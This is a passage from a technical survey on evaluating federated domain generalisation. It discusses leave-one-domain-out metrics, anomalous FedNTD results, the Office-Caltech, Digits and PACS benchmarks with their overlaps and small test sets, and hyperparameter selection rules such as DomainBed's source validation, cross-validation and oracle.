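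A fairer comparison for the sketch run would be a four-domain run limited to the same number of training images, 6,062. If that four-domain model still scored close to 89% on new sketches, the smaller training set would explain little of the 38-point fall.

Another option is to keep the model fixed and change the test data. Researchers could take the model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and compare its accuracy on new images from those three domains with its accuracy on sketches. Both scores would then share a training set, but the test domains would differ in difficulty, and an easy held-out domain could make the model look robust. The three-way split can use this comparison because such differences tend to even out over hundreds of randomly chosen clients, but they don't over only four domains.

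### A ratio with the same test images

Bai and colleagues have a cleaner measure of how much an unseen domain costs. They divide the test domain into two parts, $S'$ with 20% of its data and $S''$ with 80%, and train two models on pooled data by ordinary ERM. One model trains on the source domains alone, while the other also trains on $S''$. Both take their test on $S'$. The ratio of the two results is

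$$R_{\text{DG}} = \frac{\text{Perf}(S_{\text{source}},\, S')}{\text{Perf}(S_{\text{source}} \cup S'',\, S')},$$

where $\text{Perf}(X, Y)$ is the performance on $Y$ of a model trained on $X$. A ratio of 1 means that data from the test domain gave no advantage, and smaller values mean a harder domain to reach from the others.

The numerator and denominator of $R_{\text{DG}}$ use the same test images, so the domain's difficulty affects both. Pooled training also removes the difference in the number of clients. The amount of training data remains a confound, because the model in the denominator has more. If more data alone improved accuracy, $R_{\text{DG}}$ would be below 1 even without any domain shift.

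Three of the values that Bai and colleagues report cover most of the range:

| Dataset | What varies between domains | $R_{\text{DG}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | the writer of the characters | 1.000 |
| PACS | the style of the picture | 0.960 |
| iWildCam | the camera that photographed the animals | 0.449 |

The ratio for FEMNIST, the federated version of EMNIST, agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for new writers. In their EMNIST-62 experiment, accuracy was 85.4% on unseen clients and 86.3% on participating ones, a ratio of 0.99. A new writer is hardly a new domain by either measure, whereas on iWildCam a model trained without any data from the test cameras performs less than half as well as one trained with some.

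The PACS value of 0.960 is harder to reconcile with the FedAvg table, where dividing the held-out mean by the participating mean gives 0.67. The same division gives 0.82 for Office-Caltech and 0.46 for Digits.

Bai and colleagues train on two PACS domains and keep the others for validation and testing, so their ratio doesn't average over a full rotation. They also use a different optimiser from the other study. Their pooled model reaches 94% on the test domain, whereas FedAvg in the other study never exceeded 61% on any held-out PACS domain. An $R_{\text{DG}}$ of 0.960 would put the model trained with target data at about 98%. The 26-point fall is therefore specific to one way of training on PACS, and a stronger model can lose far less.

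Because both of its models use pooled data, $R_{\text{DG}}$ leaves out any harm that federation does. Bai and colleagues measure this separately, on fresh data from the source domains:

$$R_{\text{FL}}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{FedAvg performance at } \lambda}{\text{pooled ERM performance}}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how the domains are mixed across clients, from 1, where every client has the same mixture, to 0, where clients are as different as possible. Multiplying the two ratios to predict a federated model's accuracy on a new domain would be risky, because it assumes that federation reduces accuracy by the same proportion on new domains as on familiar ones. The loss might be small on familiar domains and much larger on new ones.

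### The FedNTD anomaly

In the tables from Huang and colleagues, one method, FedNTD, is far more accurate on held-out domains than on the domains of clients that took part. FedNTD adds a term to local training that keeps each client's predictions for the incorrect classes close to those of the server's model, in order to preserve what the model learned from other clients. On Office-Caltech, its mean accuracy is 11.71% when all four domains take part and 64.23% when each is held out in turn.

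| Office-Caltech domain | FedNTD, participating | FedNTD, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10.95 | 69.47 |
| Caltech | 10.89 | 58.66 |
| DSLR | 14.67 | 84.00 |
| Webcam | 10.34 | 44.83 |

The four-client run most likely failed. The method's accuracy on DSLR was 15% when it trained on some DSLR images, compared with 84% when DSLR was held out. Office-Caltech has ten classes, so scores of 10% to 15% are about what guessing would give. The held-out runs look normal, with accuracies close to those of FedAvg.

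FedNTD's other results also point to unstable training. With all four PACS domains taking part, it scored 93.18% on sketches but only 16.77% on photographs and 18.23% on art. With all four Digits domains, it scored 97.29% on SYN and 18.03% on SVHN. A model that fit one client at the expense of the others would produce this pattern.

In a separate test on MNIST alone, Huang and colleagues divided the digits among ten clients and made the split of labels increasingly uneven. FedNTD's accuracy fell from 85.47% to 31.41%, rose to 78.87%, and then fell to 30.18%. If uneven labels were the only cause, accuracy should have fallen steadily. FedAvg stayed above 98% throughout.

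An unsuitable hyperparameter or a fault in the code could explain this, and more seeds would help to show whether the failure is regular or occasional. Ashraf and colleagues reprint the same 11.71%, so its appearance in two benchmarks does not make it more credible. The 52-point difference is not reliable evidence that FedNTD is good at domain generalisation.

### Does one score predict the other?

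If methods that do well on participating clients also did well on unseen ones, researchers could skip the rotation, at least when choosing between methods. The same tables allow a rough check, because eight methods have scores for both conditions and can be ranked by each mean. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

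| Dataset | All eight methods | Without FedNTD |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Office-Caltech | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| PACS | −0.07 | 0.39 |

Without FedNTD, the two rankings nearly match on Digits, agree less on Office-Caltech, and agree least on PACS, where their correlation is 0.39. That correlation is mostly due to SCAFFOLD, which is last among the remaining seven methods in both rankings. Excluding SCAFFOLD as well lowers it to 0.03.

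Seven methods and one seed are too few to settle the question. On PACS, four of the seven have cross-client means between 77.93% and 78.66%, so a small change in any of them would alter their ranking. A low correlation could reflect noise in the scores as well as a real difference between the two abilities. Work on medical images has found that accuracy on seen and unseen data are correlated, so the answer may depend on the kind of domain shift.

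Large differences on individual domains are harder to attribute to noise, and the two measures can favour different methods. When all four PACS domains took part, FedProto scored 73.69% on art, 9.5 points more than FedAvg. When art was held out, FedProto scored 9.6 points less than FedAvg. FedProto would therefore have suited a gallery already in the federation, while FedAvg would have been better for one that wanted to use the model without contributing paintings.

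## What do Office-Caltech, Digits and PACS test?

The three datasets compared in the last section vary the images in different ways. Office-Caltech varies the camera and setting, but always shows objects found in an office. Digits includes handwriting, house numbers and computer fonts. PACS varies the medium, with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model that works on blurry webcam images may still fail on pencil drawings, so a method may score well on one dataset and poorly on another.

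Huang and colleagues use one client per domain and train ResNets, a common family of image-recognition networks numbered by how many layers they have.

| | Office-Caltech | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |

### Office-Caltech

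The older part of this dataset is Office, now usually called Office-31. *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) introduced it to study how an object classifier performs when the test pictures come from a different source than the training pictures. One intended use was robotics. A robot might learn what a stapler looks like from web pictures, then have to find one in a real office with a cheap camera.

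Office-31 has 31 categories of object in three domains. The Amazon domain has product pictures from the online shop, with studio lighting and usually one standard viewpoint. For DSLR, the researchers took sharp pictures of real objects in natural light with a digital single-lens reflex camera, at 4,288 by 2,848 pixels. For Webcam, they used a simple 640 by 480 pixel webcam, whose pictures have visible noise and colour errors.

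Other researchers later added a fourth domain from Caltech-256, a general collection of object pictures, and kept the ten classes that all four domains share: backpack, bike, calculator, headphones, keyboard, laptop, monitor, mouse, mug and projector. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Structured Prediction Based Selective Pseudo-Labeling* (2019) reports 2,533 images, with 8 to 151 per class in each domain.

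*Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* (2025) lists 958 images for Amazon, 1,123 for Caltech, 295 for DSLR and 157 for Webcam. The total is right, but the last two figures are almost certainly swapped, which would give DSLR 157 images and Webcam 295. In the 31-class dataset, DSLR has 498 images and Webcam 795, according to *Domain Adaptation by Mixture of Alignments of Second- or Higher-Order Scatter Tensors* (2016). *Towards Learning free Naive Bayes Nearest Neighbor-based Domain Adaptation* (2015) also describes DSLR as the smaller of the two in the ten-class version.

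If a study tests on all 157 DSLR images, each image is worth $100/157 \approx 0.64$ points of DSLR accuracy and 0.16 points of the four-domain mean. Huang and colleagues seem to have tested on far fewer. Nearly all their DSLR scores are multiples of 1/150 (85.33% is 128/150, for example), as they would be if each score were the average of five tests on 30 images. In the same way, their scores on the other three domains fit test sets of 190, 224 and 58 images. Each of these test sets would be about a fifth of its domain.

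| Domain | All images | Points per image | Likely test images | Points per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 958 | 0.10 | 190 | 0.53 |
| Caltech | 1,123 | 0.09 | 224 | 0.45 |
| Webcam | 295 | 0.34 | 58 | 1.72 |
| DSLR | 157 | 0.64 | 30 | 3.33 |

With test sets this small, a few images can change which method scores highest. FedAvg's 0.63-point rise on DSLR when that domain was held out is less than one image. FedProto's mean over the four held-out domains is 3.3 points higher than FedAvg's, but that lead depends on Webcam. FedProto is 15.5 points ahead there, which is nine images out of 58. Averaged over the other three domains, it is slightly behind.

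The test split can be even smaller when all the domains take part in training. *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* keeps 10% of each client's data for testing. For DSLR that is about 16 pictures, so each one accounts for around 6 percentage points of accuracy.

#### The same mugs in two domains

DSLR and Webcam are small, but their more serious flaw is that they show the same objects. Saenko and colleagues photographed five objects per category with both cameras, which makes about 50 objects across ten classes. DSLR has roughly three pictures of each object, and Webcam has roughly six.

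When DSLR is held out, the Webcam client therefore trains on pictures of the same mugs and backpacks that appear in the test. The run still counts as leave-one-domain-out evaluation, since the training data contains no DSLR pictures. But a high score might only mean that the model recognises five particular mugs through a better camera. In the hospital example, this is as if hospital A had already scanned all of D's patients, so the model would face the challenge of a new scanner but no new patients.

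The repeated objects may also raise scores within a domain. *FedBN* (2021) proposes that clients share all of a network except its batch-normalisation layers, and compares this with networks each trained on a single client's data. On new images from the same domain, the single-client networks scored 86.4% for Webcam and 78.7% for DSLR, but only 54.9% for Amazon and 40.2% for Caltech. If the test images were a random sample, most objects in the Webcam and DSLR tests would also have appeared in training from another angle. Another possible reason for the higher scores is that pictures from one office vary less than pictures from the web.

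Saenko and colleagues called the shift between the two cameras moderate and the shift from Amazon to either camera the most drastic. They measured both shifts with a basic classifier that gives each test picture the label of the most similar training picture.

| Training domain | Accuracy on the same domain | Other domain | Accuracy on the other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 34% | DSLR | 14% |
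| DSLR | 31% | Webcam | 25% |
| Amazon | 33% | Webcam | 3% |

Guessing among 31 classes gives 3.2%, so the classifier trained on Amazon was useless on webcam pictures. The image features of 2010 were much weaker than a modern network's, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but the ordering probably still holds. *Towards Learning free Naive Bayes Nearest Neighbor-based Domain Adaptation* left DSLR out of its experiments because DSLR behaved so much like Webcam and had fewer images.

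Amazon and Caltech also resemble each other. *Modified Distribution Alignment for Domain Adaptation with Pre-trained Inception ResNet* (2019) notes that their pictures come mostly from online merchants, while the DSLR and Webcam pictures come mostly from offices. Because only one domain is held out at a time, the training data always includes a similar one. A stricter test would train on Amazon and Caltech and hold out both DSLR and Webcam, which would be closer to the robot's problem that motivated the dataset.

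#### Why DSLR is easy and Webcam is not

Office-Caltech has held-out results for 13 methods or variants. DSLR has the highest score in all 13, while Webcam has the lowest in eight and Caltech in the other five. Because DSLR and Webcam share the same objects, that overlap doesn't fully explain DSLR's high scores.

Part of the difference may come from client size. With DSLR held out, the Webcam client has 12% of the weight in a FedAvg average weighted by data size. With Webcam held out, the DSLR client has only 7%, so the office pictures influence the model less. Image quality could also matter, since a network trained on clean pictures may not have learned to ignore noise and odd colours. The 2010 experiment doesn't support this second explanation, because moving from DSLR to Webcam reduced accuracy less than the reverse. However, results from the weak features used in 2010 may not apply to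 a ResNet.

Training on the same objects doesn't guarantee a good score either. Huang and colleagues also ran the rotation on Office-31, where FedAvg scored 14.28% on held-out DSLR and 21.51% on held-out Webcam. The task is harder, with 31 classes and no Caltech client, but a fall from 80% to 14% on the same camera suggests that something went wrong in training. The cause is hard to trace because their list of training settings includes Office-Home, a different dataset, but not Office-31.

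### Digits

All four collections in Digits have the same ten classes. *FedBN* credits USPS to Jonathan Hull, MNIST to Yann LeCun and colleagues, SVHN to Yuval Netzer and colleagues, and SYN, the only one created to study domain shift, to Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky.

| Collection | Year | What the images show | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 1994 | Handwritten digits from US mail, in grey | 9,298 |
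| MNIST | 1998 | Handwritten digits, white on black, centred | 70,000 |
| SVHN | 2011 | House numbers cropped from street photographs, in colour | About 99,000 |
| SYN | 2015 | Computer fonts with varied colours, angles and blur | About 500,000 |

The collections differ so much in size that researchers rarely give each client a whole one. If they did, and weighted clients by data size, USPS would have less than 2% of the weight. *FedBN* cuts every collection to the size of the smallest, 7,438 training images, and by default gives each client a tenth of that, or about 740 images. A client with all of MNIST would have 60,000. Papers that report results on "Digits" may therefore have trained on very different amounts of data.

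MNIST and USPS are similar, much like DSLR and Webcam, although they don't share individual digits. Each image shows a handwritten numeral in light strokes on a dark background. When either dataset is held out, the other stays in training. *FedBN* describes SVHN's images as very different from the rest. Keeping batch-normalisation layers local also helped most on SVHN, which suggests that a network's internal features have quite different averages there than on the other collections.

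#### Scores near chance

No method that Huang and colleagues tested could reliably classify SVHN images when that dataset was held out, with accuracy ranging from 7.79% to 18.44% across the 13 rows. Accuracy on SYN was between 11.88% and 15.22% in every row but one.

These scores are even worse than they look, because always giving the most common answer beats random guessing. On MNIST, a model that always answers "1" is right 11.35% of the time, and that exact figure appears repeatedly in the same benchmark's tests of sabotaged models. In SVHN's standard test set of house numbers, almost a fifth of the images are 1s. All 13 held-out scores on SVHN are lower than a model would get by always answering "1".

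The images explain some of this. A network trained on MNIST and USPS can learn to find one bright stroke in the middle of a dark square. In SVHN, a digit may be darker than its background, the background may be brick or painted wood, and parts of the neighbouring digits often show at the edges, so a rule that works on handwriting can pick out the wrong pixels. SYN also has coloured backgrounds, so when either SVHN or SYN is held out, the other is the only coloured source domain. The remaining two clients hold grey handwriting and bias the averaged model towards it.

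But appearance can't be the whole reason, because SVHN and SYN are fairly similar, both showing printed numerals in colour. A model that had learned one properly should score well above chance on the other. FedAvg had learned neither properly, since it scored only 35% on SVHN and 47% on SYN even when all four clients took part.

The training procedure may have been partly to blame. Huang and colleagues list random horizontal flipping as one of their changes to training images, and they make no exception for Digits. Flipping a picture of a dog does no harm, but a mirrored 2 can look like a 5. If they did flip the digits, the network had to learn a harder task than the one it was tested on.

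KD3A is the exception on SYN. It is a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled images from the held-out domain. It reached 34% on SYN, 84% on MNIST and 97% on USPS, but only 14% on SVHN, where even access to the test images didn't help.

Accuracy is very low on two of the four Digits domains, so the mean mostly compares methods on greyscale handwriting. SCAFFOLD's held-out mean is 43.07%, 16 points above FedAvg's. Compared with FedAvg, it scored 35 points higher on both MNIST and USPS, 1 point higher on SYN and 6 points lower on SVHN. Its higher mean is therefore not evidence of better accuracy on coloured digits, but a reader who saw only the mean could easily conclude that SCAFFOLD handles house numbers better.

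#### Versions with MNIST-M

Some studies use a different set of collections under a similar name. Digits-DG, a version from research on pooled data, replaces USPS with MNIST-M, which Ganin and Lempitsky made by blending MNIST digits with patches of colour photographs. The version used for FRAug, a federated method that creates extra training features, makes the same replacement. *FedBN* uses both USPS and MNIST-M, for a total of five domains.

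The swap changes every run in the rotation. In one of the four runs, the test images are now coloured instead of grey. The other three runs have a new source domain. When SVHN is held out, the model now trains on two coloured collections instead of one, which should make SVHN easier.

MNIST and MNIST-M can also contain the same handwriting. If a study draws both from the same original digits, holding out MNIST still leaves those digits in the training data, on busy backgrounds. The usual version of Rotated MNIST has the same problem. A mean over MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN and a mean over MNIST, USPS, SVHN and SYN therefore come from different tests, and comparing them can't show which method is better.

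### PACS

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built PACS because they thought the existing benchmarks were too easy and had the wrong purpose. The usual domains were all photographs that differed only in camera or picture selection, and deep networks already handled much of that difference. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections, simply training a network on all the source domains together beat every earlier domain generalisation method.

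"Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization", which introduced PACS, also criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on photographs, which are plentiful. Someone who needs a model for a new camera can usually train it on pictures from that camera. Sketches, or paintings in a particular style, may be too rare for that, so a model has to learn from other kinds of image. The argument is less convincing for hospitals, where a new machine may produce many scans, but privacy rules and the need for diagnoses limit their use in training. A change of camera arguably resembles the differences between hospitals more closely than a change from photographs to sketches does.

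Li and colleagues took the photographs from Caltech-256, Sketchy and Google Images, the sketches from Sketchy and the TU-Berlin collection, and the paintings and cartoons from Google Images.

#### How large the shift is

To check that PACS really was harder, Li and colleagues measured the distance between source and held-out domains in two ways. The first used a network that had already trained on photographs. They averaged the network's features over all the images in a domain and turned the average into a probability distribution. The shift is then

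$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}\left(D_i^{s}\,\|\,D_j^{t}\right),$$

where $D_i^{s}$ is the distribution for source domain $i$, $D_j^{t}$ the one for held-out domain $j$, $n$ and $m$ the numbers of each, and $\lambda_i$ a weight that allows for the domains' different sizes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. With one domain held out, $m$ is 1. The average over all choices of held-out domain was clearly larger for PACS than for VLCS.

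This measure is crude, since two domains can have the same average features and still look quite different. It also depends on which features the photo-trained network extracts. The second measure, which is easier to interpret, is the accuracy lost by training on the other domains instead of the test domain. Li and colleagues found an average loss of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS.

#### From texture to outline

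A photograph of an elephant shows grey, wrinkled skin, shadows under the belly and probably some grass. A painting keeps most of this detail, a cartoon usually has flat colours and bold edges, and a sketch has only lines on white paper. The four PACS domains range roughly from a lot of surface detail to none, but the elephant's outline is recognisable in all of them.

Ordinary training doesn't force a network to use an object's outline. If skin texture and background colour are enough to tell elephants from guitars in photographs, paintings and cartoons, the network can reach a low training loss without learning much about shape. The held-out sketches lack those cues. By contrast, a network trained on sketches has had to learn shapes, which are also present in photographs.

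Li and colleagues' results with pooled data follow this pattern. They used AlexNet, an early deep network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The table lists these results beside Huang and colleagues' FedAvg scores.

| Held-out domain | AlexNet, pooled data | ResNet-34, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 87.70 | 52.28 |
| Art | 63.30 | 46.16 |
| Cartoon | 63.13 | 60.74 |
| Sketch | 54.07 | 51.12 |
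| Mean | 67.05 | 52.57 |

In the pooled results, photographs are by far the easiest domain and sketches the hardest, with a gap of 34 points. The network was pretrained on many photographs, so the photo domain is not truly unseen. One of the older methods that Li and colleagues tested scored even higher on photographs, at 91.78%, which they attributed to its using the photo-trained features unchanged. They also called photographs the least useful domain to hold out, because photographs are plentiful.

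*Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) provides further evidence about texture. It repaints the training images in the style of other pictures, including a large collection of paintings. This changes colours and textures but leaves shapes mostly intact, so a network can no longer rely on surface detail. Accuracy improved on all four held-out domains, most of all on sketches, as one would expect if reliance on texture was a main cause of the failures there.

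Sketches also differed from the other domains in the network that Li and colleagues designed, where the extent of parameter sharing between source domains can vary by layer. In one of the middle layers, the domains shared more when sketches were held out than when they were among the sources, presumably because photographs, paintings and cartoons are relatively alike.

#### Why the order changes in the federated benchmark

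The order is different in the FedAvg column, where cartoons are easiest, paintings are hardest, and photographs score about the same as sketches. Paintings score lowest in all of the benchmark's 13 rows except KD3A. Photographs score highest in eight rows and cartoons in five.

The two columns differ by 35 points in accuracy on photographs but by only 3 on sketches, even though ResNet-34 is the stronger design. Earlier training on photographs would give this kind of advantage, large on photographs and almost absent on sketches. The photo domain may therefore be easy as much because of the network's earlier training as because of the pictures themselves.

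The result on paintings is harder to explain. They were also FedAvg's worst domain when all four clients took part, at 64%, so some of the difficulty comes from the paintings themselves, which range from near-photographic portraits to loose brushwork. The weighting of clients may add to it. When paintings are held out and clients are weighted by data size, the sketch client gets 49% of the weight and the cartoon client another 30%. A model trained mainly on simple outlines might do reasonably well on new outlines but badly on detailed paintings. This effect would disappear if clients were weighted equally, which would be one way to test for it.

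A single ranking of PACS domains from easy to hard would therefore be misleading. Sketches are hard for a network that has learned to rely on texture, and paintings seem to be hard for one that hasn't learned much about texture. The likely reason a method improves the score on one domain depends on which of these networks the researchers started with.

#### Flaws in PACS

Sketchy is a collection of photographs and drawings that people made from them. PACS takes both photographs and sketches from it, so some held-out sketches may be drawings of photographs in the training set. Such a sketch would be as unfamiliar in style as any other, but it would repeat the pose of an animal in a training photograph. This overlap is much looser than the repeated objects in Office-Caltech and probably matters less.

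The task is also simple because the seven classes in PACS are very different. A network rarely has to tell similar things apart, although horses and giraffes may look fairly similar in a rough sketch. Good results on PACS therefore don't show that a method can preserve fine distinctions, such as the difference between two kinds of tumour, when the style changes.

### Other image datasets

Researchers run the same rotation on several other datasets. In the table below, the image counts for Office-31 and Office-Home come from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Structured Prediction Based Selective Pseudo-Labeling*, and the other three counts are for the versions in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed.

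| Dataset | Classes | Domains | Images | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 31 | Amazon, DSLR, Webcam | 4,110 | Camera and setting |
| Office-Home | 65 | Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World | 15,588 | Medium and background |
| VLCS | 5 | Caltech, LabelMe, Pascal VOC 2007, SUN09 | 10,729 | How people chose the photographs |
| DomainNet | 345 | Clipart, Infograph, Painting, Quickdraw, Real, Sketch | 586,575 | Medium |
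| Terra Incognita | 10 | Four sites with wildlife cameras | 24,788 | Place, lighting and background |

Office-Home is in some ways a larger PACS, with household and office objects instead of mostly animals, but its domains are less uniform. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the art domain as a mixture of sketches, paintings, ornaments and other styles, which PACS would separate. Holding out this domain tests several changes at once, and a model may handle the paintings but fail on the sketches without the score showing it.

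VLCS has the mildest change in appearance because every domain consists of ordinary photographs. Its domains also differ in difficulty, which the average score doesn't show. In the pooled experiments by Li and colleagues, the plain network scored 93.40% on Caltech, which left little room for improvement, and between 62% and 68% on the other three domains.

DomainNet is by far the largest, but federated studies often use only a small part of it. *FedBN* keeps the ten most common classes, and *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* also uses ten. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on those subsets and 0.3% on the full dataset, so a DomainNet score is hard to interpret without the number of classes.

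Terra Incognita is the only one of the five datasets whose domains are separate camera locations. A wildlife camera stays in one spot, so its pictures all have the same trees and the same light, and a network can learn to associate an animal with a background. Moving to a new camera location resembles moving to a new hospital much more than changing from photographs to clip art does.

Three recent federated papers use PACS. *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* uses it alongside Office-Caltech and DomainNet, but tests on the participating clients' own domains. *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (2025) holds out PACS domains, and *FedUDG* (2026) combines PACS with DomainNet. Three papers are too few to show which dataset researchers in 2025 and 2026 use most.

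## How can the model be chosen without using the held-out domain?

Before testing a model, researchers have to choose its learning rate, the round at which to stop training and several other settings. Normally they train a few candidates and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. This works in ordinary supervised learning because the validation and test examples come from the same distribution. In domain generalisation, the only labelled examples available come from the source domains. If hospitals A, B and C compare candidates on their own scans, the most accurate one may rely on a quirk of their scanners, and a candidate they rejected might have worked better at hospital D.

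Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They therefore regard a domain generalisation method as incomplete until its designers specify how to select the model. Some earlier papers did not specify this, so their researchers may have used the test data to choose the model. If so, one method may have scored higher than another because of tuning.

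### Reporting the best round

Suppose researchers train on PACS photographs, paintings and cartoons for 50 rounds and check the model every ten rounds. The accuracies below are invented.

| Round | Source validation images (%) | Held-out sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 48 |
| 20 | 80 | 57 |
| 30 | 85 | 53 |
| 40 | 87 | 58 |
| 50 | 88 | 54 |

The same training run scores 54% if the researchers decide beforehand to report round 50, and 58% if they use the scores on the sketches to pick the best round. Hospital D could not get the extra four points, because it would need labelled scans from its own scanner to find out that round 40 was the best.

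Reporting the best round also favours unstable methods. A competing method that stays at 56% from round 20 onwards would be two points ahead at round 50, but two points behind if the comparison used each method's best round.

Chance alone can inflate the score in this way. If accuracy fluctuates independently and normally around a constant level, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of five checks is on average 2.3 points above that level, and the highest of 50 is 4.5 points above. Neighbouring rounds of real training are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with the number of checks.

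### The three rules in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed software offers three selection rules. Suppose sketches are the held-out domain and there are 20 hyperparameter settings to compare.

For **source validation**, the researchers set aside 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons. They train a model with each setting on the other 80%, then keep the model with the highest accuracy on the three pooled validation sets. The rule assumes that training and test examples have similar distributions, so a model that does well on new cartoons should also do well on sketches. Domain shift breaks this assumption, although the rule may still separate good settings from bad ones.

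**Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** imitates the final test by leaving out each source domain in turn. The researchers choose the setting with the best average accuracy on the domains left out:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} A_k\left(w_{h,-k}\right).$$

$M$ is the number of source domains (here three), $w_{h,-k}$ is the model trained with setting $h$ on every source domain except $k$, and $A_k$ is its accuracy on domain $k$. They then retrain on all three source domains with the chosen setting. The rule assumes that the source and held-out domains are drawn from one wider distribution of domains. In practice, it also relies on the best setting for two training domains also working well for three.

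**Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on validation images from the held-out domain, which in DomainBed are 20% of the sketches. It needs no assumption about how the domains are related, because it uses labels from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods, but they think it can help in studying methods that still lack a good selection rule.

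*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* limits oracle selection to 20 queries per method, one for each setting, and considers only the final model from each training run, which rules out picking the best round. An oracle score can still be too high because selection uses test data, or too low because the limit restricts how many settings researchers can try. The paper recommends labelling oracle results clearly and never comparing them with a baseline tuned without an oracle.

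### How the rule changed DomainBed's results

The table shows the held-out accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) on pooled data under each rule. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit helps predict its label, but the strength and direction of that link vary by domain.

| Dataset | Source validation | Cross-validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
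| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| **Mean** | **67.0** | **63.8** | **68.9** |

Cross-validation's assumption fits the task best, yet on average it did 3.2 points worse than source validation. Without Colored MNIST, the gap shrinks to about 0.8 points. That dataset has only three domains, so each cross-validation model trains on a single one, where colour looks like a reliable clue. If colour has the opposite meaning in the validation domain, cross-validation may favour settings that learn very little.

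The 2.4-point gap on PACS is harder to dismiss, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their results do not show that source validation is "the right way" to tune hyperparameters.

Oracle selection scored about 2 points higher than source validation, with most of the gain on Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. The gain on Terra Incognita was 5.5 points, so the candidates evidently included better models that were not found by comparing accuracy at the familiar camera sites. On Office-Home the oracle score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

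The choice of rule can also change which method looks better. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every source domain. Its average accuracy was 1.0 point below ERM's with source validation but 0.3 points above it with oracle selection. The reversal came from Colored MNIST, where IRM's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. Using oracle selection for IRM but source validation for ERM would have given IRM a lead of 2.2 points.

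### Validation when the server has no data

In a federation, the server has to choose a model without holding any validation images. It can send the averaged model to the clients after each round, and they can test it on images they have set aside and return their accuracies. If client $k$ has $n_k$ validation images and reports accuracy $a_k$, the accuracy on the pooled images is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k a_k}{\sum_k n_k},$$

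so the server can apply DomainBed's source validation without seeing a single image.

*FedUDG* instead gives every labelled client equal weight. Each reserves 20% of its data, and the server keeps the model from the round with the highest mean validation accuracy. The invented figures below, for hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, show how the weighting can change which model is chosen.

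| Round | A | B | C | Mean weighted by size | Equal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94 | 80 | 60 | **86.4** | 78.0 |
| 40 | 88 | 84 | 72 | 85.2 | **81.3** |

Equal weighting seems better suited to domain generalisation, since A's size is no reason to expect hospital D to resemble it. But it makes the choice depend more on small validation sets. If each Office-Caltech client reserved 20% of its images, DSLR would have about 31 and Caltech about 225. With three source clients, a changed prediction on one DSLR image would move the equally weighted mean accuracy by about 1.1 points, which could easily change the chosen round.

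Clients without labels cannot report accuracy. In the smallest PACS arrangement in *FedUDG*, only three of the nine clients have labels, so the model is chosen by the accuracy they report. In another experiment, only one source client has labels. When the SUN09 photographs in VLCS are held out, for example, the model is chosen using validation images from Pascal VOC 2007 alone.

Validation scores can also reveal information about the records used to compute them. *FedUDG* includes a version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what the server receives. Its stated privacy budget covers only the training records, but the server also uses results from the labelled clients' validation records to choose the model. Adding noise to those results could protect the validation records, but it would make the choice of round less reliable.

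Cross-validation is harder in a federation. To leave out cartoons, the server has to exclude every client that holds them, so it needs a record of which clients share a domain. Cross-validation also takes many more rounds of communication than source validation. With 200 rounds per training run, as in *Hypernetwork-Driven Model Fusion for Federated Domain Generalization*, comparing 20 settings for one held-out PACS domain would take 4,000 rounds with source validation and 12,200 with cross-validation, including the final retraining.

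### Reserving a domain for validation

Bai and colleagues keep one or more domains out of training and use them only to choose the model. On PACS, they train on cartoons and sketches, validate on art paintings and test on photographs. For each method, they try eight hyperparameter settings and keep the one that does best on the paintings. They also use the paintings to choose the communication round before testing on the photographs.

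One of their experiments suggests why validation on familiar domains might mislead. They kept the total computation on PACS fixed and varied how often 100 clients sent their models to the server. Accuracy on the held-out domain was highest with about ten communication rounds, whereas theory predicts that more frequent communication improves accuracy on the clients' own domains. Researchers who chose the frequency by in-domain accuracy could therefore set it too high.

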